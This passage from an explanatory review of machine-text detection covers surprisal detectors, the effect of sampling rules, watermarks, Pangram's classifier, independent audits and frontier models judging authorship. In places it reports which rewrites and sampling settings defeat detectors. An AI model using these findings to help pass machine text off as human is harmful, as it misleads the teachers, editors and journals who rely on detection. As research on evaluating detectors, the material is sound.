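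Basani and Chen (2025), in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, developed the idea into a detector called DivEye, which calculates nine numbers from the sequence of surprisals. Four describe their distribution: the mean, the variance, the skewness (whether a few tokens are far more surprising than the rest) and the kurtosis (how common extreme values are). The other five depend on the order of the tokens. Two are the mean and variance of the change in surprisal from each token to the next. The last three are calculated from the differences between successive changes: the variance, the entropy (how irregular the values are) and the autocorrelation (whether neighbouring values are related). A classifier trained on labelled texts combines the nine numbers, so DivEye is not purely zero-shot.

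The order of the surprisals can matter even when their distribution is the same. Rearranging 1, 2, 1, 3 as 1, 1, 2, 3 leaves the mean and variance unchanged, but lowers the variance of the changes between consecutive surprisals from 2.33 to 0.33. The mean change, one of the nine numbers, adds very little because it depends only on the first and last surprisals. It is the last minus the first, divided by the number of steps, which is 0.67 for both sequences.

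To support their approach, Basani and Chen used GPT-2 to measure surprisal in 200 human essays and 200 essays by GPT-4-Turbo. Surprisal varied more within the human essays, and their averages also differed more from one essay to another. Basani and Chen attribute this to spontaneous and creative choices, but the measurements don't show that this is the cause. Names, quotations, technical terms and spelling mistakes also produce peaks in surprisal, so an essay full of typing errors would look "diverse" by these measures.

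Further evidence shows that averaging token likelihoods can discard most of the signal. In *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), average likelihood had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.73 on passages by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A regression trained on the separate token likelihoods reached at least 0.98. Training on passages from the same generators gave the regression an advantage, but the information it used was already in the token probabilities.

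### Results in 2026

These methods still work well on unedited text from small and older models, but they do badly when a model rewrites a person's writing. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) tested both cases with four small open models. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 to rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal. The table gives the share of machine texts caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

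| Machine text | Source | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited output of four small models | Perrone and Romano | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| The same output, rewritten by the model that wrote it | Perrone and Romano | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Human texts rewritten by the small models | Perrone and Romano | 30.8% | 15.1% |
| Human abstracts rewritten by Llama 4 Maverick | Nakajima and Mizuno | 20.2% | 30.3% |
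| Human abstracts rewritten by GPT-4 | Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Human abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 | Nakajima and Mizuno | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Human abstracts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | Nakajima and Mizuno | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The strict false positive rate only partly explains the low figures, since the median AUC across the 23 versions was only 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.67 for Binoculars. Improvement in the models does not fully explain them either, because GPT-4, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, was among the hardest to detect.

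The unseen prompt may explain this. When a model rewrites an abstract, its prompt contains the whole human original, which determines nearly every fact, name and number in the result. A reference model without the original assigns these details lower probabilities than the rewriting model does. This would also explain why a second pass over machine text does much less damage, since the original is itself predictable. Perrone and Romano found that the gap was related to both who wrote the original and how heavily the model changed it, so the prompt is probably not the only factor.

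The weakest results come from *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, November 2026), an audit in which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.57 at separating US government texts from rewrites in a deliberately AI-like style. On the 38 passages rewritten by 2026 models, the AUCs were 0.37 and 0.39, so the detectors usually rated the rewrites as more human than the originals. The cause is unknown. Reversing the scores would not be a safe remedy, because a user would have to know beforehand which texts need it. Rewriting with a more ordinary instruction can make text more predictable. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), the perplexity of personal narratives under GPT-2 fell by 23% when GPT-5.4 rewrote them, 9% when Claude Sonnet did and 4.5% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

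Other 2026 tests on unedited output are much more favourable. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), Binoculars had an average AUC of 0.98 over nine combinations of data set and generator, and plain log likelihood had 0.87. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.96 on news and 0.99 on stories by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was only 0.69 on biomedical text by GPT-4, so it can perform poorly even on unedited text. These results do not establish how well the methods work on unedited text from the leading models of late 2026, which are two years newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

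### Predictability, dullness and error

These scores all measure how predictable a text is to a particular reference model, either in absolute terms or relative to an expected value. Gehrmann and colleagues wrote that they were looking for "the statistical signature and not the content of text" and distinguished their task from detecting misinformation.

A text can be predictable without being dull. If a famous speech appeared many times in a reference model's training data, the model will give its words high probabilities, however original they were when first spoken. Recipes and safety notices should be predictable, and careful prose by someone writing in a second language may be too. A text can also be predictable without being repetitive. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured 200 texts with GPT-2 and with gzip, a program that shrinks files by finding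 repeated strings. The machine texts had a lower average perplexity than the human ones, 30 against 40, but gzip compressed them less well, which suggests that they were less repetitive. Part of this difference could be due to length, since gzip compresses short texts poorly.

The link between token probability and error is weaker still, because a false statement can be more predictable than a true one. The claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is false but very common, so a model may give it a high probability. A correct report of an unexpected experimental result will contain improbable words because it is informative.

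Even when an error makes a text less predictable, it barely changes the score. Suppose a wrong date in a 300-token text adds 3 nats of surprisal, which makes that token about 20 times less probable than the right one. The average surprisal rises by 0.01 nats and the perplexity by 1%. In the human texts measured with gzip and GPT-2, perplexity averaged 40 with a standard deviation of 19, so no perplexity threshold could pick out the text with the wrong date. In some collections of model outputs, predictable texts might still contain more errors, or fewer, but someone would have to check the facts separately to find out.

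## How sampling rules fool people and help detectors

Even if a language model's probabilities matched human writing exactly, its text could still be too predictable, because the sampling rule can favour likely words. Developers often choose such a rule to prevent blunders. Suppose a model has to continue "She opened the door and saw a". The table shows how often each word would come next under four rules.

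| Next word | Untruncated | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 40% | 50% | 44% | 62% |
| woman | 25% | 31% | 28% | 24% |
| dog | 15% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| policeman | 10% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| heron | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| thousands of other words together | 4% | 0% | 0% | almost 0% |

Untruncated sampling uses the model's probabilities as they are. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and scales up their probabilities until they add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards likely tokens without excluding any, and a temperature above 1 shifts it towards unlikely ones.

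Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every step, even after "The capital of France is", where only one is right. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the model assigns most of the probability to a few.

Some words in the last row, such as "burglar", would suit the story, and others, such as "Tuesday", would be nonsense. If nonsense had a 1% chance at every token, 85% of 192-token passages would contain at least one nonsensical word, and readers would notice. Top-k and nucleus sampling prevent this, but they also remove "burglar" and "heron" and make "man" more common. Nobody who reads one story will find "man" suspicious. But in 1,000 top-k continuations, software could count "man" about 500 times where the model's probabilities imply 400, and find no uses of "heron" where they imply 60.

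### Readers and classifiers on the same text

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, tested this trade-off on people and software. They generated text from GPT-2 with untruncated sampling, top-k sampling (k = 40) and nucleus sampling (p = 0.96). For each rule, they trained a separate classifier by fine-tuning BERT, an existing language model from Google, which means training it further on labelled examples. Each classifier's data consisted of about 210,000 machine excerpts and about 200,000 human ones. The excerpts were 192 tokens long, or roughly 150 words. The human excerpts came from the same kinds of web page as GPT-2's training data, so the classifiers could not rely on differences in genre.

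The first human readers were Mechanical Turk workers. Their accuracy stayed around 50% even on full excerpts, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human", although about half the texts were machine-written. Ippolito and colleagues then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them as a group. The students were 71% accurate overall on full excerpts.

| Sampling rule | Fine-tuned BERT | Classifier that only counts tokens | Trained students |
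|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Nucleus | 81% | 60% | 77% |
| Untruncated | 79% | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for BERT. The middle column, which helps explain why, shows the results for a classifier that ignored word order and only counted how often each token occurred. It did nearly as well as BERT on top-k text, but was not far above chance on the other text. Top-k sampling had therefore changed how often ordinary words appeared, and the students did not notice.

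Ippolito and colleagues report that people generally get better at detecting machine text, and software gets worse, as the sampling rule allows more unlikely words. Their results only partly fit this trend, because the students did best on nucleus text, which allows fewer unlikely words than untruncated text. However, each student figure is based on fewer than 90 judgements of 50 machine excerpts, so the six-point gap between nucleus and untruncated text could easily be chance. The 13-point gap between top-k and nucleus text is less likely to be.

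The students and the classifiers used different evidence. Students caught machine text through changes of topic and false statements, such as a description of Atlanta as the "information hub of the nation's capital". If top-k text fooled the students because it had fewer of these faults in quality, then the text that classifiers detected most easily also had the fewest visible errors. That is an inference from the students' accuracy, because nobody counted the errors in each set.

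### When the sampling rule changes

The BERT classifiers often failed on text generated with a different sampling rule from their training text. One trained on top-k text was 90.1% accurate on more top-k text, 57.1% on nucleus text and 43.8% on untruncated text, which is worse than guessing. It had probably learned to identify machine text by an excess of common words, which untruncated text lacks. A classifier trained on untruncated text was only 47.8% accurate on top-k text. The classifier trained on nucleus text did best overall, with at least 78% accuracy on all three.

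The performance of detectors that use token probabilities can vary much more. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, respond to the same 2,000 prompts under 37 sampling settings. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.94 at 0.9 and only 0.02 at 1.1, where it rated almost every machine text as more human than almost every human one. A mild penalty on tokens that had already appeared in the text reduced its AUC to 0.07.

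Binoculars treats surprising text as human, and a high temperature makes text extremely surprising. At a temperature of 1.1, the average perplexity was 612, compared with 14 for the human texts. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to flag text that is too surprising. This would help Binoculars, but not Fast-DetectGPT, whose scores for human text and text written with the mild penalty overlapped almost completely.

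The settings that defeated the detectors did not produce good writing. Dubois and colleagues describe the output at the highest temperatures as often nonsensical, with grammatical errors and even changes of language. When a setting made the vocabulary roughly as varied as in human writing, detection was harder but still possible. Binoculars had an AUC of 0.92 for top-k with k = 100, and 0.77 for a rule that excluded only very unlikely tokens. A classifier trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each one.

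### The human words that a rule forbids

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often common sampling rules would have excluded the token a human writer chose. They ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open models and checked each token against the rules. Top-k sampling would have excluded 18% of human tokens with k = 10 and 8% with k = 50. Nucleus sampling would have excluded 8% with p = 0.9 and 4% with p = 0.95.

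The median human token ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text. People mostly write words that the model ranks as likely, with an occasional word from far down its list.

On the whole, the models gave rare words probabilities that roughly matched how often human writers used them, but the sampling rule then reduced those probabilities to zero. If a perfect model gives 92% of its probability to a set of words, the writer's word should fall outside that set 8% of the time. The measured exclusion rates were close to this.

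If each token in a human passage had an independent 8% chance of being forbidden by the sampling rule, only about one 192-token passage in nine million would contain no forbidden tokens. Forbidden tokens tend to cluster, so the true proportion of such passages is higher. Still, someone who knew the model, the prompt and the rule could recognise text generated under that rule almost every time by checking that it contains no forbidden tokens.

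Ippolito and colleagues applied GLTR's rank counts to their excerpts, using the same GPT-2 that had written the machine text, and got an AUC of only 0.52 for top-k, which is hard to understand. Text sampled with k = 40 contains no token ranked lower than 40th, while human text should contain several ranked lower than 100th, so the counts should have separated the two almost perfectly. Ippolito and colleagues suggest that the human excerpts resembled GPT-2's training data too closely, but that would not remove people's rarer words, so the low score may reflect a fault in the test.

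Sampling rules exclude content words more often than function words. Garcés Arias and colleagues tagged the parts of speech in 600 passages and scored them with three sizes of GPT-2. Top-k sampling with k = 10 would have excluded 42% of the tokens in content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numbers) and 12% of those in function words. With k = 50, the shares were 24% and 3%. Grammar often allows only a few function words in a given place, while dozens of verbs or adjectives may fit in a single place.

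### Two numbers are often enough

Garcés Arias and colleagues also generated 1,862,394 texts with six open models, using 59 settings of five rules: top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, temperature sampling, beam search and contrastive search. Beam search develops several continuations in parallel and outputs the most probable one it finds. Contrastive search chooses among the k most likely tokens but penalises repetition.

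Their classifiers received only two numbers for each text. One was its predictability, meaning the average log probability of its tokens under a separate reference model. The other was its lexical variety, calculated from the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were not repeats. The AUC averaged about 0.97 and ranged by rule from 0.948 for top-k to 0.997 for beam search.

That average was measured under favourable conditions, because each classifier was trained and tested on one model, one kind of text and one setting. When Garcés Arias and colleagues mixed the settings and tested on a model absent from the training data, the AUC was still high, at 0.93, which suggests that different models leave similar traces. A classifier trained only on the largest GPT-2, from 2019, did about as well on five newer models as classifiers trained on those models. The settings are also not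 exact, because the generation software's defaults could add another cut-off to the one under study.

If excluding human words makes text detectable, a rule that excludes fewer of them should produce text that is harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with probability floors, which exclude only tokens below a minimum probability, however many remain. In the door example, a floor of 5% would keep "heron". The most permissive floor would have excluded 4% of human tokens, about half as many as nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, while keeping a similar number of tokens on average.

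With Alibaba's open model Qwen2-7B, the fewer human tokens a rule excluded, the less detectable its text was, and the most permissive floor lowered the AUC by 0.14. The results with GPT-2 were mixed. The same floor lowered the AUC by 0.11 under one type of classifier but raised it by 0.01 under another, and some other floors raised it under both. Excluding human tokens is therefore probably one cause of detectability, but this test covered only two models and does not show how much of the effect exclusion explains. Nobody rated the quality of the text these rules produced.

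### Detectability and rated quality

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested quality separately, using 300 ratings from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025). That study used 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews, each with six continuations, one by the human author and five by Qwen 2.5-7B under different rules. Two of the researchers rated every continuation from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from.

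The rank correlation between rated quality and the classifier's estimated probability that a machine wrote the text was 0.097 (p = 0.092). If anything, the more machine-like texts received slightly higher ratings. If the 300 texts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.21. This is good evidence against a strong link in this collection, but it doesn't show that there is no link. A rank correlation can also miss a curved relationship, for example if both very predictable and very unpredictable texts are bad.

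The larger collection did contain both kinds of bad text. When asked to continue an officer's service record, Llama 3.1 with beam search wrote nearly identical sentences saying that he commanded the 1st Battalion, then the 2nd, the 3rd and the 4th. Qwen 2 with one setting of contrastive search produced garbled strings of half-words. The classifier put the probability of machine authorship at 1.00 for the first text and 0.88 for the second.

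Beam search was the most detectable rule and had the lowest average rating, 2.00. Contrastive search included the least detectable settings, with an AUC as low as 0.53, but its average rating was only 2.30, compared with 3.26 for the human continuations. The low AUCs of some contrastive settings were therefore no sign that the rule produced good text.

The comparison for contrastive search is weaker than it looks because the AUC of 0.53 came from one simple classifier on fiction written by a DeepSeek model, while the ratings were of encyclopedia and news text by Qwen 2.5. The ratings therefore don't show that readers disliked the texts that the classifier failed to detect. Other settings of contrastive search had an AUC of 1.00. The ratings also come from only two raters and one model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The detection results are also limited, since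 they mostly concern open models writing English passages of at most 256 tokens.

### Sampling in current assistants

Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested two commercial chatbots, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and found an AUC above 0.98. Both models are several generations old. The companies controlled both the training and the sampling, so the test can't separate their effects. Post-training may concentrate probability on fewer words before any sampling rule applies.

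Users of the newest assistants often cannot choose the sampling rule. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature, p or k. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because lower values may cause loops or worse reasoning. The software developer Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores all three settings. In the OpenAI developer forum discussion *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message that allows only a temperature of 1.

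A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but a company can still exclude unlikely tokens without telling its users. The older experiments show how such a cut-off makes text detectable, but not how much it contributes to the detectability of a current assistant's text.

Some developers now deliberately use sampling to make their assistants' text detectable. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that when a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally decides. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Each word still appears about as often as before, but someone with the key can check whether a long series of choices matches the key. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* dates Google's use of a similar watermark in Gemini to 2024.

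In internal tests, Anthropic found no effect of its watermark on content, creativity or readability. Google DeepMind had earlier compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference. The watermark is weak in short texts, in lightly corrected human writing, and where only one next word is right, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Companies that sell general detectors don't have Anthropic's key, so they still have to rely on the wording.

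## Trained classifiers and general-purpose models as detectors

Perplexity and similar measures use criteria that their designers chose in advance, whereas training adjusts a classifier to separate labelled human and machine texts by whatever differences it can use. Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT classifiers this way, but these often failed when the sampling rule changed. A commercial detector has to handle almost any text from almost any assistant, so it needs much broader training data.

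### How Pangram trains its detector

Emi and Spero (2024) of Pangram Labs describe the company's commercial detector, Pangram, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. The classifier is a transformer, the kind of neural network that most language models use. They started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, before ChatGPT. More than half were reviews, a quarter were books, and only 23,000 were student essays.

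The machine texts need more care, because a classifier trained on human restaurant reviews and machine essays about climate change could separate them by topic alone. For each human text they use, Emi and Spero therefore have a language model write a counterpart, which they call a synthetic mirror. For a review, the prompt gives the business, the star rating and the length. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the human essay and then writes its own essay with that title, at about the same length. Some prompts include the opening sentences of the original so that the model continues in a similar style. Emi and Spero also remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

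Matching the texts like this removes most differences in subject and length, so the classifier has to rely on how a model writes about a subject. Since the mirrors come mostly from chatbots, their writing includes habits that post-training adds. Emi and Spero warn that detection does not reliably show whether a text is factual.

Accuracy levelled off at around 400,000 texts, and adding more random pairs, up to a million texts, did not raise it above 98%. Emi and Spero think this happened because most texts are too easy. Under the usual training rule, the size of each correction is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. A text that it already labels correctly with 99.9% confidence therefore produces a correction 500 times smaller than one on which it is undecided. With millions of easy texts, the classifier spends nearly all its training time on examples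 that barely change it.

Their solution, hard negative mining, looks for the human texts that the classifier gets wrong:

1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 examples from nine kinds of writing.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect those that it labels machine-written.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these mistakes from each kind of writing, about 80,000 in all, and have language models write a mirror of each.
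4. Add the mistakes and their mirrors to the training data, and train again.
5. Repeat until the new classifier is no better than the last one.

The size of the pool matters because mistakes are rare. The first classifier's false positive rate of 2.29% would give about 550,000 mistakes in 24 million documents, while the final rate of 0.02% would give fewer than 5,000. If Emi and Spero added only the misjudged human texts, the classifier could learn that anything resembling them is human. Adding a mirror of each one, as in step 3, means the classifier has to learn a finer difference between the two.

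They tested the classifier on about four million human documents kept out of the mining. After mining, the false positive rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles and from 1.81% to 0.02% on reviews. These documents came from the same collections as the training data, so email, which the classifier was not trained on, is a better test of how it handles new kinds of writing. The report gives the false positive rate on email after mining as 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another. The classifier missed about 2% of machine-written emails.

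*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version a false positive rate of 0.0041%, a false negative rate of 0.34% and an AUC of 0.9916. These three figures cannot all describe the same texts at one threshold. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts at such a low false positive rate has an AUC of roughly 0.9966 or more, because allowing more false positives never reduces the share it catches. The figures probably come from different test sets, so 0.34% may not be the rate at which Pangram 4 misses machine text in general.

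### An outside audit

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025), of the University of Chicago's business school, tested four detectors with no declared financial interest. The detectors were Pangram, the commercial products GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free classifier that OpenAI had trained on text from GPT-2. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres: novels, résumés, news, blogs, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a matching set.

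The free classifier was close to useless on the newer models' text. The commercial detectors did well on long passages and worse on short ones. For each length group, the table gives the highest error rate in any genre for human texts, and in any combination of genre and model for machine texts. Each genre has its own threshold.

| Typical length | Pangram: false positives | Pangram: misses | Originality.ai: false positives | Originality.ai: misses | GPTZero: false positives | GPTZero: misses |
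|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 to 1,000 words (novels, résumés) | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 200 to 460 words (blogs, news) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 80 to 130 words (reviews) | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| Under 50 words | 2.5% | 22% | rejected some texts | rejected some texts | 3.3% | 44% |

The 22% and 44% look worse than they are because both appear to be based on only nine passages, all very short news texts by Claude Opus 4. Every rate in that group is a multiple of one ninth, so Pangram's 22% would mean it missed two passages.

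Jabarian and Imas also measured how much machine text each detector would miss if an institution accepted a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35%, depending on which model had written the text. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of it. Jabarian and Imas therefore call Pangram the only detector that meets such a strict cap without losing its ability to catch machine text.

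GPTZero failed completely under the strict cap on false positives because it exceeded the cap by about four passages. It wrongly flagged 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.71%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it had evidently given those 14 nearly the highest possible score. The cap allows about ten, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the machine text, which would be good enough for many purposes. Pangram is better, but the strict cap exaggerates its lead.

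The test was also fairly easy. Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, some with no full stops, which hardly resemble a modern assistant's prose. One example of very short machine text is Claude Sonnet 4 declining to write a joke and offering other help, and such a refusal is easy to detect. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, which makes every detector look slightly better than it would on new text.

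Later evidence supports the low false positive rate. In a 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram flagged none of 495 human texts, although a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would also flag none of them about one time in twenty. Pangram is less reliable on text in an unusual form. According to *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 detected only 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files.

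### How much editing makes a text machine-written

These error rates are calculated as if every text were written either by a person or by a machine, but many texts are written by both. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags count as false positives depends on what the detector is meant to find. A journal that bans all use of language models would want to know about the editing, but a journal that permits language editing would be accusing authors who had followed its rules if it acted on the flags.

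Pangram responded to this problem in version 3.0 by replacing the labels "human", "AI" and "mixed" with a score for how much a model contributed. But a single score cannot distinguish a chemist who asks a model to correct a paper's grammar from a student who asks a model for an argument and then writes it up without the model's help. A detector that examines only the wording will flag the chemist, although for many purposes the student's conduct is more serious.

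### Asking a chatbot

In May 2026, readers accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the writer's story, asked Claude whether a model had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. They had some reason to, because a language model has no memory of the texts it has produced, and earlier chatbots had wrongly claimed to have written students' essays.

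By the end of the year, asking a chatbot had become a good way to detect machine text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave general-purpose models one text at a time, with no labelled examples, web access or other tools. They asked each model to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and then estimate what share of the text was due to AI. Their main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public data sets, including news, fiction, student essays and peer reviews.

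Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none. This difference is too small to show that Pangram is more accurate on human texts, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.03% would make no mistakes on that many texts about one time in twenty. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had similar accuracy and cost $27 per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with $376 for Pangram.

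Nobody had trained these models specifically to detect machine text, and their ability to do it is recent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate at judging who had written the words. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability by combining results from many benchmarks.

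If a public data set was in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the texts along with their sources. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that people or models had written after the training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorisation cannot explain much of the result. They also used 1,000 news articles published after all the models came out. They had no independent record of who wrote these articles, so they compared the models' verdicts with Pangram's. The verdicts agreed 93% to 98% of the time, though the detectors could be making the same mistakes.

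Some of the researchers have an interest in the result. Bradley Emi, who helped design Pangram's method, works for Pangram Labs, which also donated credits for its detector. Another researcher works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. But the finding that a general-purpose model can match Pangram at a fraction of the price hardly favours Pangram Labs. Desai and colleagues also cite a separate evaluation from September 2026 by the testing company Vals AI, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

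### Words and ideas

The prompt called for separate judgements about who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the wording. Each can come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. The chemist's paper has human ideas in machine prose, and the student's essay is the reverse.

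Detecting machine text by its plots and arguments is very different from detecting it by token probabilities. Paraphrasing a story with a model can replace nearly every word, and a different sampling rule can change how often each word appears, but the plot and the moral may stay the same. If machine-made plots and arguments have distinctive features, a detector could recognise them in any wording.

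Desai and colleagues took the distinction from IdeaLens, a detector trained to judge where ideas came from, which some of the same researchers published in October 2026. To test IdeaLens, its developers built TwiceTold, a collection of stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. The table gives the accuracy of the judgements about ideas in the 860-document sample.

| Detector | Human ideas, human prose | Machine ideas, human prose | Machine ideas, machine prose | Human ideas, machine prose |
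|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 98% | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 72% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 62% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 30% | 91% | 98% |
| IdeaLens | 100% | 68% | 84% | 93% |

Only the two mixed combinations test whether a detector can judge ideas separately from prose. A program that judged the prose perfectly and gave the same answer for the ideas would score 100% in the first and third columns and 0% in the other two.

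The last column is easier than it looks because it includes human texts that a model had only polished. The lightest edits in one data set changed a median of 2% of the words, so nearly all of such a text is still the person's, and it is not hard to see that the ideas are human. The polishing is harder to spot, and the best general-purpose models correctly judged the prose of these texts as machine-written only about 80% of the time. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on them because Pangram is designed to ignore very light editing.

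That leaves the second column as the real test, and it contains only 50 documents. IdeaLens classified 34 of them correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon 31 and GPT-6.1 Sol 36, which are too close to rank. Claude Fable 5.2 classified 49 correctly, clearly more than the others. This result is strong evidence that a model can recognise a machine's ideas when a person has put them in their own words, at least in short stories like those in TwiceTold. It is an open question whether it could do the same for a legal argument or a research plan.

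These 50 documents also strongly affect the overall scores, because Desai and colleagues weight the four combinations equally. Classifying one more of these stories correctly raises a detector's average by half a percentage point. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 79.5% for ideas, well below IdeaLens's 86.3%, although Argon did better on the two columns that involve machine prose.

### The cues that models cite

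Pangram gives a score without reasons, while a general-purpose model can explain its verdict. For a TwiceTold story about a lantern and a firefly, Claude Fable 5.2 estimated that 90% of the ideas and 10% of the prose came from AI, and both verdicts were correct. It cited many stock choices and a moral stated outright at the end as signs of AI ideas, and slips such as "mistook greatness with size", which it considered a person's mistake, as signs of human prose.

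The same kinds of cue recur across models and texts. Pairs of models mostly cited the same evidence in a text and interpreted it the same way, though they agreed less about which piece was decisive. Hedged assertions point to machine prose, explicitly stated themes and morals to machine ideas, and precise factual or technical detail to human ideas. Earlier studies had found some of these features by other means. StoryScope, a 2026 study of machine-written fiction, found that different models write stories with similar narratives.

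Some of these cues are clearly connected with quality, but a sign of human authorship can be either a strength or a flaw. Many readers would prefer a story that doesn't spell out its moral, and most would want precise details in a technical report. In the firefly story, however, the sign of a human writer was bad grammar. Precise details are also useful only if they are correct, and a model can cite them as evidence of a human author without checking them.

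A model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 cited dates in some of its explanations, but they had little effect on its answers. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, it cited a date in the text as evidence that the text predated language models. When it used this argument about texts that expressed human ideas in machine prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%, which suggests that the dates had misled it. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on at most four of them, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper open model, did depend on the dates and changed its verdict about the ideas in 30 of the 190 documents.

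Writing an explanation before answering can still make a model more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy at recognising human ideas in machine prose rose by more than ten points when the prompt asked for observations before the verdict.

### Naming the lab

If all assistants wrote alike, a detector could recognise machine text but not tell which company's model wrote it. To test whether they do, Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 75 briefs. They then asked five models to name the source of each text, without giving them a list of candidates.

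| Model making the judgement | Correct lab, for texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Correct lab, for texts from eight other labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

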